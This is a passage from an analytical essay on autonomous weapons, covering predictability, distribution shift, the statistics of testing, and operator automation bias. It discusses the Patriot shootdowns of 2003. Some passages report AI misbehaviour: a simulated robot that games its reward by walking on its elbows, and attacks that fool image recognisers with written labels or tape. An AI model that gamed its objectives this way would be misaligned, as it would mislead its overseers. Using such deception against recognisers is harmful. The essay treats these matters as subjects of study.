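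All of these limits make a weapon less useful. A drone allowed to search only two streets for five minutes will often return, or crash, without having found a target. Commanders want autonomous weapons partly to search large areas for a long time, which is the use whose outcomes are hardest to predict.

### Does more autonomy mean less predictability?

Many critics think it does, and for some of them it is the main objection to these weapons. In a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus surveys three well-known ethical arguments against autonomous weapons and finds that some of them do not distinguish these weapons from older ones. He still concludes that autonomous weapons are problematic for now because they lack predictability.

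The argument behind this has several premises:

1. The more of a task a machine carries out alone, the more choices it settles after launch, on the basis of what its sensors detect.
2. The people who launch it do not know what its sensors will detect.
3. People who do not know this cannot anticipate the machine's choices.
4. The effects of the attack depend on those choices.
5. If a person made the same choices, they would be easier to anticipate.

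Premises 1 to 3 imply that more autonomy means less operational predictability, and premise 4 extends this conclusion to outcomes. Premise 5 often goes unstated, but without it the argument shows only that autonomous machines are unpredictable, not that they are more unpredictable than the alternative.

None of the premises involves a malfunction. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for CNAS, assumes that the weapon can do its basic job lawfully under most conditions and discusses the risks that remain. Scharre admits that this assumption is contestable, but a reader who grants it still has to answer the argument above.

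Premise 1 is close to true by definition. The others are less secure, and three machines put them under some strain.

**A defence gun on the open sea.** The Phalanx in automatic mode does everything from searching to firing, but far from land its crew can still predict a lot, contrary to the argument. Hardly anything there except an incoming missile has the speed and course that make the gun fire, so the crew has a good idea of what the sensors will detect, and premise 2 is nearly false. Premise 4 also gives the argument little support here. The crew doesn't know the exact second when the gun will fire, but shooting down one missile has much the same effect as shooting down another.

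PAX, a Dutch peace organisation critical of autonomous weapons, accepts in *Increasing Complexity* (2023) that guns like the Phalanx have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns, partly because they stay in a fixed position, which automatically restricts the area they operate in. A ship moves, however, so its crew has to maintain this restriction. If the ship sails close to an airport or joins a crowded fleet, premise 2 becomes true again, even though the gun hasn't changed. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could switch them off.

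A police officer fourteen hours into a shift is driving a bomb-disposal robot toward a man in a parked car. The robot has almost no autonomy. Its arm moves when the officer pushes the joystick, so its technical predictability is excellent, but that doesn't make the officer's decision to push the joystick predictable. The ICRC lists limited attention, a limited field of perception, stress and fatigue among the weaknesses of human control, and this officer, who sees the scene through a camera, may be suffering from all of them. The man in the car might be safer facing a machine that followed a simple rule, so Premise 5 looks doubtful.

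I think the claim that low autonomy makes a robot predictable can be partly defended by distinguishing reliability from predictability. A sergeant who has worked with tired officers knows roughly how they go wrong. They react late, miss things at the edge of the picture and lose patience. A tired officer is unreliable but fairly predictable, and the sergeant can send him home. According to the ICRC, image-recognition software makes "mistakes that a human never would", so a supervisor's experience with people is a poor guide to it. Low autonomy therefore doesn't guarantee predictability, but the remaining unpredictability is a kind that police forces have long experience with.

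All five premises hold for a drone that searches a town for an hour. The drone can reach every street, the people who launched it cannot know who will be there fifty minutes later, and hitting a military truck outside a depot has very different effects from hitting the same truck outside a school. Premise 5 holds in most cases, since a pilot with a video link would notice the school and could ask for instructions. A narrower profile, such as the Harpy's, would help with some of this, but the users still wouldn't know which radar the drone would hit or who was nearby.

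So the argument holds for the town but not for the sea. Autonomy seems to lower predictability mainly by making the weapon's behavior depend on its surroundings, and the effect depends on how varied those surroundings are. An autonomous weapon in an empty place may be quite predictable, and so may a teleoperated weapon in a busy place if its operator is alert and can see.

In 2021, Spazian and colleagues summarised UNIDIR's research and reached a compatible position. They thought that limited autonomy could be feasible and lawful in certain tasks and under certain conditions, but that systems that carry out every step of a mission alone were probably neither technically feasible, nor militarily desirable, nor legally permissible. The Swedish test in January 2026 weakened the claim about feasibility, but it took place on a snowy test range inside a map that people had drawn, in conditions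 much more like those at sea than those in a town.

### Correct behaviour that nobody wanted

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known general account of these difficulties, which it calls the *predictability problem*. It defines an AI system as predictable to the extent that the people who deploy it can say in advance what it will do.

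They argue that nobody can account for every possible source of error, because so many people and steps are involved in designing, building and deploying an AI system. They also argue that even if the designers made no errors, the system could still produce results that are formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen when switching it on.

The ICRC describes a simulated robot that shows how this can happen. Its developers rewarded it for walking with as little contact as possible between its six feet and the ground. It learned to flip onto its back and walk on its elbows, which fully met the stated goal by reducing the contact to zero. Similarly, a weapon with the goal "stop vehicles from crossing the river" might destroy a bridge that its own side would soon need.

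Eliminating faults would not make such cases predictable. An engineer who investigated the six-legged robot would find no fault, and the robot was 100% reliable as measured by its reward. As early as 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that learning machines might develop strategies that would baffle their programmers.

Taddeo and colleagues recommend assessing the team of people and machines together, instead of the AI system alone. In the case of the tired officer, a test of the robot by itself would have found nothing wrong. Their other main recommendation is to adapt a principle from safety engineering, under which the people responsible must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practical". Blanchard and colleagues explain that, in British practice, this principle sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. Taddeo and colleagues add that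 the greater the impact of the decisions a system supports, the less risk its users should accept.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the account to language models that advise commanders. It treats unpredictability as inherent in such models, but agrees with Taddeo and colleagues that thorough evaluation can reduce it.

The account has weaknesses when applied to weapons. "What will it do?" covers the system's actions but little about who is nearby, so a system's actions could be predictable while their outcomes are not, as with the landmine. The safety principle also comes from a setting in which a factory owner weighs the cost of a guard rail against the risk to workers, and a regulator checks the result. In war, more caution usually means losing some military advantage. The attacker estimates that loss, and the people at risk live on the other side of the front,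 so "reasonably practical" could be interpreted very loosely. Taddeo and colleagues themselves say the principle would not be enough on its own.

### When surprise is the point

Some operational unpredictability is useful. If the people outside the tunnels could predict every turn the drone would take, they would already have a map and would not need to send the drone. The same applies to any machine people use because it can respond to things they don't yet know about.

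Simpson argues in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that a large part of AI's military value will depend on "unpredictable brilliance." One example is the 37th move that the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move shocked the expert commentators, and the program estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Later analysis suggested that the move won the game. Simpson also describes simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0. It tended to attack head-on with its gun, which human pilots avoid because it is extremely dangerous and their training forbids it.

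It is an old idea in warfare that an attack is harder to defend against if the enemy cannot predict it. But when an AI devises the attack, commanders on its own side cannot predict it either. Simpson is mainly concerned with software that recommends plans. A commander using it has to decide whether to trust a plan with obvious risks and no visible benefits, and may lose a decisive advantage by rejecting it. With an autonomous weapon, the commander has no chance to review the weapon's later choices, having accepted them all by launching it.

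Unpredictable actions may be acceptable if the possible outcomes are bounded. Although nobody foresaw AlphaGo's move 37, observers knew the program would place one stone on an empty point of a 19-by-19 board. Blanchard and colleagues argue that a weapon's unpredictability is also limited, because its hardware and software restrict what it can do. They suggest that a highly unpredictable system with a negligible impact might be acceptable under certain conditions.

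This seems right but incomplete. The tunnel drone and the defence gun in the middle of an ocean would both pass, but the bound also has to be of the right kind.

The bound has to limit harm, and a boundary on a map limits only location. The operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone set a fairly tight bound on location by sending it to one gas station, and three people still died. To bound the harm, they would have needed to know that nobody was within range of the blast, or at least how many people could be.

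The bound should also not depend on the software whose choices are hard to predict. A ten-minute fuel supply limits the search, and a mechanical stop keeps a gun from turning toward the shore, whatever the classifier does. An instruction to avoid crowds is weaker because it works only if the classifier recognises a crowd.

Finally, a small warhead may keep the worst result of a single launch within what a commander could justify, but if every drone has the same flaw, the worst result of the operation is that harm multiplied by the number of drones. In a town, the worst case would often be so bad that no commander could accept it. The commander would then have to rely on the worst case being unlikely, which requires trust in how the software will perform outside its tests.

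## Learning systems and the limits of testing

Developers usually split a collection of pictures at random, train an image recogniser on one part and test it on the other, as Colijn and Podar (2025) describe in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A high score shows that the recogniser can handle new pictures from that collection, but not that it can handle those from a weapon's camera at the front, which will come from outside it.

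### How a recogniser passes its tests and fails in use

When training and test pictures come from the same collection, both can lack the same situations. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of pictures of 18 types of military vehicle, held by the Dutch research institute TNO. The researchers compiled about 50 pictures of each type from public sources, put 16 of each in the training set and kept most of the rest for the test. Public photographs of tanks tend to be sharp, with the tank in the middle, so a tank half hidden behind a barn may appear in neither part. In that case, the recogniser doesn't learn to handle such a tank, and the test doesn't detect the problem.

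A large training set can have the same problem. *BMD-45* (2026), a study of traffic cameras, describes one with 1.21 million vehicle labels but only about 8,200 different vehicles, because the cameras filmed the same vehicles frame after frame. A detector trained on that set scored 0.336 out of 1 on footage from other street cameras, while the same design scored 0.838 after training on footage from those other cameras.

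This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it meets in use. For robots that look for landmines, *SULAND v2* (2026) lists causes such as changes in soil texture, vegetation, shadows, season, slope and camera angle, and notes that few studies test for them. The camera itself can also cause a shift. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), detectors abruptly lost their targets when a thermal camera automatically adjusted its contrast.

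In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) tested one classifier on vehicles in three public combat videos from Ukraine. It labelled 81% of them correctly in the first video, 45% in the second, which was of poor quality, and 88% in the third. The sample is small, with 289 pictures in all, but a commander who knew only the first and third results would have had no reason to expect the second.

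In a larger test, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight families of detectors found people and vehicles in footage from military sites in France and Norway. No public model could have seen this footage in training. The study used the usual measure, average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3%. On small objects seen from the air, where a weapon would often most need accurate detection, none reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

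These figures probably understate how well military recognisers perform. The detectors had no training on military pictures, and the scoring sometimes penalised harmless mistakes, such as a box around a tank that left out its barrel. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial.

Such training helps less than the test scores suggest, though. When Van Woerden and colleagues trained the final layer of one model on their military pictures, its accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6% to 88.0%. But when they covered the pictures with increasing amounts of artificial snow, the share of that accuracy the model kept fell from 54% before the training to 36% after it. Multiplying each share by the matching accuracy on clear pictures gives the average accuracy across all levels of snow, which rose only from about 30% to 32%. These averages include pictures completely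 covered by snow, so only the comparison between them means much.

#### The wrong clues

A recogniser can also label pictures correctly by relying on something other than the object. Training strengthens whatever helps predict the label, including the background. If nearly every tank in the collection stands in a muddy field, mud becomes evidence for "tank". The test pictures have the same mud, so relying on it improves the test score. In use, the recogniser may miss a tank on a clean road or flag a tractor in a muddy field.

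Alblas and colleagues suspect something like this in their own model. Pictures on the internet show dogs in all kinds of settings but military vehicles in rather similar ones, and the model's internal representation of a vehicle seemed to include some of the vehicle's surroundings. Van Woerden and colleagues made heat maps of the parts of a picture that most influenced another model. Without rain, these parts were on the vehicle. When artificial rain covered 20% of the picture, they began to spread into the background, and at 70% most of them were off the vehicle. Heat maps are only a rough guide to what a model uses, but these were consistent with the model's loss of accuracy.

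#### Deception

An image recogniser on a battlefield has to cope with enemies who look for its weaknesses, as well as with bad weather. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked a little like an 8, which made a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerate to 85. In another experiment, a paper label reading "iPod" made a recogniser classify an apple as an iPod. A mine-clearing robot might miss a bomb with "soccer ball" written on it for the same reason.

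Deception makes a test score much less informative. An error on one picture in a million would hardly matter if pictures arrived at random, but an enemy who finds that picture can put it on every tank. If the picture hides the tank, an autonomous weapon may keep searching and attack the next thing that matches its target description, which could be a civilian truck.

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons required them to work as expected "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries" (quoted in Ilachinski, 2017). In *AI, Robots, and Swarms*, Ilachinski found that the testing practices of the time could not check whether they would.

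#### Learning after deployment

A recogniser that keeps learning in use gradually becomes different from the version that was tested. Suppose a drone treats each vehicle it has attacked as a confirmed example of a target. After a few wrong attacks on delivery vans, it becomes more likely to attack vans, and each new attack strengthens the error. Colijn and Podar imagine a weapon that learns to treat the enemy's logistics as valuable targets and ends up attacking bridges and power plants. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did not change in this way. But no test before launch could rule out such changes, because they depend on what the weapon encounters afterwards.

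### Known unknowns

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) is named after failures that are sure to happen but whose form nobody can foresee. They are sure to happen because conflict is more varied than any sample of data and enemies deliberately interfere with the data. Nobody can foresee their form because testers can only test for conditions they have thought of.

Two examples in Popular Science show how failures that testing misses differ from ordinary ones. At a demonstration in October 2020, a sensor company's software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The error was serious, but people saw it, so they could fix it or warn soldiers about it. In the other example, an infrared sensor mistakes the heat from several radiators close together for a group of people. If this never came up in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the machine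 until after it had fired.

Self-driving cars provide some evidence that such failures are common. Cummings sorted the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four categories. In half of the crashes, the car had probably braked for an obstacle that did not exist, and another vehicle hit it from behind. A third followed unexpected actions by other road users. In one of these, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a self-driving car, which also hit her. The self-driving car then failed to detect that she was underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet to the kerb. According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the other two categories, missed objects and bad plans, which together made up 17% of the crashes.

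The phrase "impossible to anticipate" in the summary of *Known Unknowns* is probably too strong. Cummings also writes that researchers had long known that a car's sensors could detect obstacles that were not there, though they apparently did not know how often this would happen or that it would lead to cars being hit from behind. Engineers can likewise often predict the type of error a weapon will make, such as mistaking some warm objects for people, without being able to predict which objects or where.

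After the cars had been on the road for a few years, the companies had discovered many previously unknown failures and could work on them. Armies will find this harder because they cannot practise attacks in an inhabited town and, as Cummings notes, they seldom share what went wrong.

### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a weapon passes every trial. How low must its failure rate be?

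If the weapon fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A run of 3,000 trials without a failure supports only the claim that a weapon's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A single failure in those trials would raise that bound to about 1 in 630. A weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still get through all 3,000 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. An army that launches 1,000 of these weapons a day could therefore have about one failure a day despite a perfect test record. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, it would need 300,000 trials without a failure, which would take more than eight years at 100 trials a day.

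The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, and pictures often are not. If a detector made no mistakes on the 1.21 million vehicle labels in the traffic set, a tester could divide 3 by 1.21 million and report a failure rate below 1 in 400,000. But the set contains only about 8,200 different vehicles, and counting each vehicle once raises the bound to 1 in 2,700. Even that bound is too low, because many of the vehicles passed the same cameras in the same light.

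If 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in fog, the bound on the failure rate in fog is about 10%. If none took place in snow, the trials provide no bound for snow. The 3/*n* bound also does not hold against an enemy, because it limits how often failures happen by chance, and an enemy does not choose conditions at random.

Testing is still useful, but it is much better at showing that a weapon is bad than at showing that it is good enough. Even 100 trials can expose a terrible weapon, and a clean record is real evidence if the trials took place in the right conditions.

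### Several machines at once

Two machines that have each passed their tests can still fail together, because each one's output can change the conditions in which the other operates. In the 1991 incident with the *Jarrett*, one ship's chaff and another ship's gun both worked as designed, but the gun hit a friendly battleship.

The number of possible combinations of behaviours grows very quickly as machines are added. If one drone has 10 possible behaviours, testers can try all of them, but two such drones have 100 combinations and ten have 10 billion. Varying the weather adds still more cases. Testers can use their own side's machines but will rarely have the enemy's, so they cannot test some of the most important combinations.

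UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between the parts, so what happens in one directly affects another. The report compares this with "flash crashes" on financial markets, in which trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Some experts fear a similar chain of reactions between the weapons of two hostile states.

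A rival school, high reliability theory, holds that good organisation can prevent accidents even with very dangerous technology. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control support the theory because they have fewer accidents than one might expect. But their crews train constantly and can see and correct small errors. UNIDIR doubts that the theory applies to weapons that operate almost entirely apart from the people who launched them, and this doubt seems reasonable, at least where the weapons also have no radio link.

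Adding more machines as a safeguard may not help. UNIDIR notes that backup systems can cause accidents because they add interactions and encourage people to take risks. Backups that share software can also make the same mistake. If three drones use the same classifier and all label a bus "troop carrier", a commander might count three confirmations when the evidence is closer to that from a single drone.

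Waymo's cars show how identical software repeats an error across a fleet. The cars kept driving around stopped school buses, which is illegal in the United States because children may be crossing. Cummings reports that Waymo had to recall all of its self-driving vehicles. Because the cars share software, one correction can fix them all, but a drone without an antenna cannot receive a correction in flight.

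### Language models in weapons

Alblas and colleagues used a vision-language model as the classifier for the Ukrainian videos. Such a model learns from pictures paired with text, so the user only has to type in the names of the categories. This appeals to armies because they have few pictures of some vehicles, and the user might be able to add a new enemy vehicle just by typing its name.

It also lets someone change a target profile in seconds, without any testing of the new category. Military vehicles are rare in such a model's training data, and the buyer may know little about that data. Because the model connects pictures with words, writing in a picture can cause it to misidentify objects. The recogniser that misidentified an apple as an iPod was CLIP, an early vision-language model, and TNO's classifier is a later model of the same type.

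Generative models, which produce text or plans, are further from use in weapons. Cummings writes that the vast majority of AI in weapons still follows rules written by people, but that interest is growing in generative AI that would both devise a plan and carry it out. She considers such AI highly unsuitable for weapons. She bases this partly on GPT-4's poor performance on spatial tasks, which is weak evidence about models several generations newer.

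Her other objection, that the same input can lead to different outputs, does not depend on how capable the model is. Unlike a label, a twenty-step plan may have no single right answer for testers to compare it with. If the model writes a different plan the next day, a successful trial of the first plan is fairly weak evidence that the second will work.

### The remedies

**Realistic simulation** lets developers run millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to stage, but how much they learn depends on what the simulation leaves out. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, simulated night vision by turning ordinary drone photographs grey, brightening them and adding a green tint. They then trained and tested a detector on the result. It scored 0.70 on the simulated night images and 0.60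 on plain grey ones, whereas one would expect real darkness to make detection harder. The simulation removed colour but kept the edges and shadows that the daylight camera had recorded. Even on the simulated night images, the detector missed about a third of the objects. In mild simulated fog it missed 44%, and 38% of its detections were wrong.

Cummings argues that no system that learns from data can mature through simulation alone, and wants governments to pay for physical test ranges. On a range, the system can be tested with real cameras and real dust, and a team playing the enemy can look for tricks the designers missed. But conditions on a range still differ from those in a town in its third year of war.

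Formal limits on where and when the machine may act are meant to keep the recogniser in conditions like those of its tests, without changing the recogniser itself. PAX observes that older defence guns were easier to judge partly because their users were beside them and could adapt them or switch them off when the situation changed.

Engineers can check mathematically that a weapon will follow a simple rule such as "do not fire outside this area or after 14:00", provided it has accurate position and time data. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that such proofs were not possible for learned systems, but engineers can now prove some narrow properties of some networks, for example that small changes in brightness will not change a label. Proving that a recogniser never mistakes an ambulance for a tank would require a mathematical definition of an ambulance. Limits on area and time also do not stop conditions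 from changing within them, for example when fog arrives.

A weapon with a confidence threshold holds fire unless the recogniser's score is high enough. This works well when unfamiliar conditions produce low scores, but the score comes from the same network that those conditions have made unreliable. The heat-camera benchmark of small-drone detectors shows how badly a threshold can fail. On familiar data from one collection, 3% of detections were false, compared with 76% when the detector had been trained on other data. In part of the benchmark, detectors also missed more than half of the real targets at the chosen threshold, so raising it to remove false alarms would have meant missing even more. If a ship's gun holds fire on a real threat because the score is too low, the ship may be lost.

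A separate program could watch for unfamiliar conditions instead. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies such monitors, with a search-and-rescue drone as its example, and measures whether and how quickly they detect a change. A monitor that needs a few hundred pictures to detect a change may be fine for a rescue drone, but an attack drone could have struck by then.

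Freezing a weapon's software after testing prevents it from learning, so every copy in the field stays the version that passed. But the conditions in which the weapon is used can still change. Colijn and Podar point out that armies may change their uniforms during a war, which makes a recogniser trained on the old ones less accurate.

An enemy can also study frozen software for as long as it stays in service. Ilachinski mentions a 2016 program that worked out the rules controlling the robots in a swarm just by watching them. If the enemy recovers the code, as Ukrainian experts reportedly did from Russian drones, it could test thousands of camouflage patterns against that code on its own computers and paint its vehicles with the best one.

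So the developers eventually have to update the software and test it again, including on tasks it already did well. Liezenga and colleagues retrained their detectors on civilian pictures taken from drones. One detector's score on footage from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, while its score on footage from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%. Developers who tested only on footage from the air would have missed this decline.

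Strictly, each update also resets *n* to zero, because the 3,000 clean trials were run on the old version. Engineers can reuse some of the evidence if they know exactly what the update changed, but with a learned network they usually don't. At 100 trials a day, repeating the full series takes a month, so an army that updates its drones every month would always be flying a version that it had either just finished testing or not finished testing. The army would also need people to run the trials, and Cummings reports that the United States has significantly reduced its workforce for testing AI.

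## What operators and supervisors understand

Because tests cannot find every failure, armed forces also rely on people to catch errors as they happen. An operator approves the machine's actions one by one, or a supervisor watches it and can stop it. Neither arrangement helps much unless that person can tell in time that the machine is about to do something wrong.

### Who needs to understand what

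Suppose a drone's classifier relies on mud to identify tanks, so it sometimes labels tractors as tanks. The developer needs to know about the mud to fix the problem. The commander doesn't need to know the cause, but does need to know that the drone makes mistakes over farmland. The operator has to recognise a tractor on a small grey screen before approving an attack on it, and may be able to do so without knowing why the drone got it wrong. A developer who can explain the error might still miss the tractor on the screen. Calling a system "understandable" therefore makes little sense without saying who has to understand it and for what purpose.

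People can often predict what a machine will do without understanding why. A pilot who has flown the same type of drone for months may know that it loses track of trucks that drive into the shade, but know nothing about its software. The pilot's prediction is based on past flights, so a software update can make it wrong.

Experience is also a better guide to some outputs than to others. As Pfaff (2026) explains in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, a soldier can check a tank that software has flagged by looking at the sensor data. Nobody can check in advance whether a battle plan written by software will work. Even the result may not show whether the plan was good, because a plan can fail even if it was the best one available, or succeed even if it relied on a spurious correlation.

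A person can also understand a machine without being able to predict what it will do. Even an engineer who wrote all of the tunnel-mapping drone's software could not say where it would turn.

Understanding how a system works is most useful to operators in situations they have not seen before. An operator who knows that an air-defence system judges threats by speed and course can work out that the system might mistake a friendly jet diving toward it for a missile, even if this has never happened. A perfect record alone would give the operator no reason to expect that mistake.

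### Losing track of the situation

Researchers use the term *situation awareness* for a person's grasp of what is going on. Mica Endsley's standard account, as described in the UNIDIR report *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), divides it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. A supervisor watching a drone over a town might perceive a white van at a crossroads, comprehend that it is collecting wounded people, and project that it will reach a crowded hospital entrance in about a minute. A sharper camera would help mainly with the first level, perceiving the van.

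Situation awareness tends to fall when a person stops doing a task and starts watching a machine do it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives several reasons. People who monitor a screen for a long time miss things, and they come to trust a machine that has always worked. They also process information less actively. For example, a pilot on autopilot can read the altitude without using it, whereas one flying by hand has to use it to decide what to do next.

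Automation can also hide the signs of trouble. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 with a failing engine. The autopilot compensated for the loss of power, so the crew did not notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then fell thousands of feet toward the Pacific before the crew recovered control.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the effect in an experiment published in 1995. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules, and had different amounts of control over the decisions. When the program failed, they had to decide alone. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and participants who had kept more control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from active to passive processing.

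In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an "automation conundrum" in which the more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less likely its operators are to be able to take over when needed. A supervisor who has watched a drone identify 5,000 targets correctly is probably poorly prepared to notice if it then mistakes an ambulance for a target.

#### How strong is the evidence?

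A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −1, if performance worsened with every increase in automation, to 1, if it improved with every increase.

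While the automation worked, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51, so more automation generally helped. When it broke down and people had to do the task by hand, the correlation was −0.34. The correlation between the degree of automation and situation awareness was −0.29. Engineers call this pattern the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has farther to fall.

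The harm seemed greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. Across the experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this figure is much less reliable than it looks because only two of them appear to have measured that performance. For a weapon, the boundary lies roughly between identifying objects and selecting one to attack.

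The evidence on situation awareness is also mixed. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect and two found that it rose. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is among the clearest showing a fall, with a correlation of −0.84. Endsley also worked with Kaber on one of the two experiments that found a rise.

In that experiment, 30 students had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before they reached the centre, at ten levels of automation. In some trials the automation failed three times, for a minute each, and the students had to take over. In others the researchers froze the screen and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen next. The students eliminated the most boxes when they made all the choices and the computer only helped to carry them out. Yet their situation awareness was generally higher with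 more automation, perhaps because they had more time to look at the screen.

Nearly all of these experiments took place in laboratories, and most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system. They regard complex systems as different in kind from simple ones, not just larger. People in a real command post could do better than the laboratory results suggest, because the staff are experienced and several people can notice an error, or worse, because much more is going on.

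*Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) describes an experiment closer to the use of weapons. In one condition, a computer located and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. In another, the computer did everything. Participants responded faster on a monitoring task when the decision to release the weapon was theirs. This suggests that having a real decision to make helps keep people alert, but faster responses don't show that they judge targets better.

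### Following bad advice and ignoring good advice

An alert operator can still trust the machine too much. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

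Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both errors in about 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had either 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

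Overall, participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they understand. Changing an answer is not a mistake if the advice is right, so these figures measure how much people relied on the AI but don't directly measure how often they were wrong to rely on it.

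In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with the 702 civilians in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%. The trial totals behind these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate that about 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of civilians' answers followed it.

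The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the instructions described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when the instructions said it was still being tested. The description made almost no difference for the civilians.

Training may explain these results, but the groups differed in other ways too. The cadets got 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the civilians, who could have got 50% by guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier, before ChatGPT made many people familiar with AI's mistakes.

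Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would be a serious problem if true, but the figure is doubtful. They write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 516 trials for the cadets, roughly the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). Many of the "rejections" therefore probably came from cadets who were already right and kept their answers.

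The participants were not under fire, and a mistake had no consequences for them. Two real cases show how much harder it is to judge a machine's output in combat.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can fire at them automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft in separate incidents, killing three people.

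On March 23, a British Tornado was descending on its return to base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew checked for the transponder signal that should have identified the jet as friendly but received none, most likely because the transponder had failed. They fired, killing both men on board the jet.

The crew saw the aircraft only as a symbol on a screen, with a speed, an altitude, a course and the computer's label. They had no working link to their headquarters, so they could not compare their picture with a wider one. The British military inquiry found that the criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so a jet coming in to land could meet them. A crew who knew this might have doubted that an object flying toward a friendly airbase was a missile, but this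 crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

The inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Puscas writes that Patriot operators had 10 seconds to veto the computer's solution. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had no safe way to find out whether the object was a missile, and waiting would have been very dangerous if it was.

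On April 2, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that it had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. According to Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending to wait before firing. But the officer had misjudged the state of the system, which was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

Puscas attributes the shootdowns partly to confusing and sometimes incorrect displays and partly to poor training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, concluded from experience with such systems that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". The Patriot crews were formally supervisors with the power to object, but they saw little on their screens that would have made them doubt the computer.

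### The Vincennes, 1988

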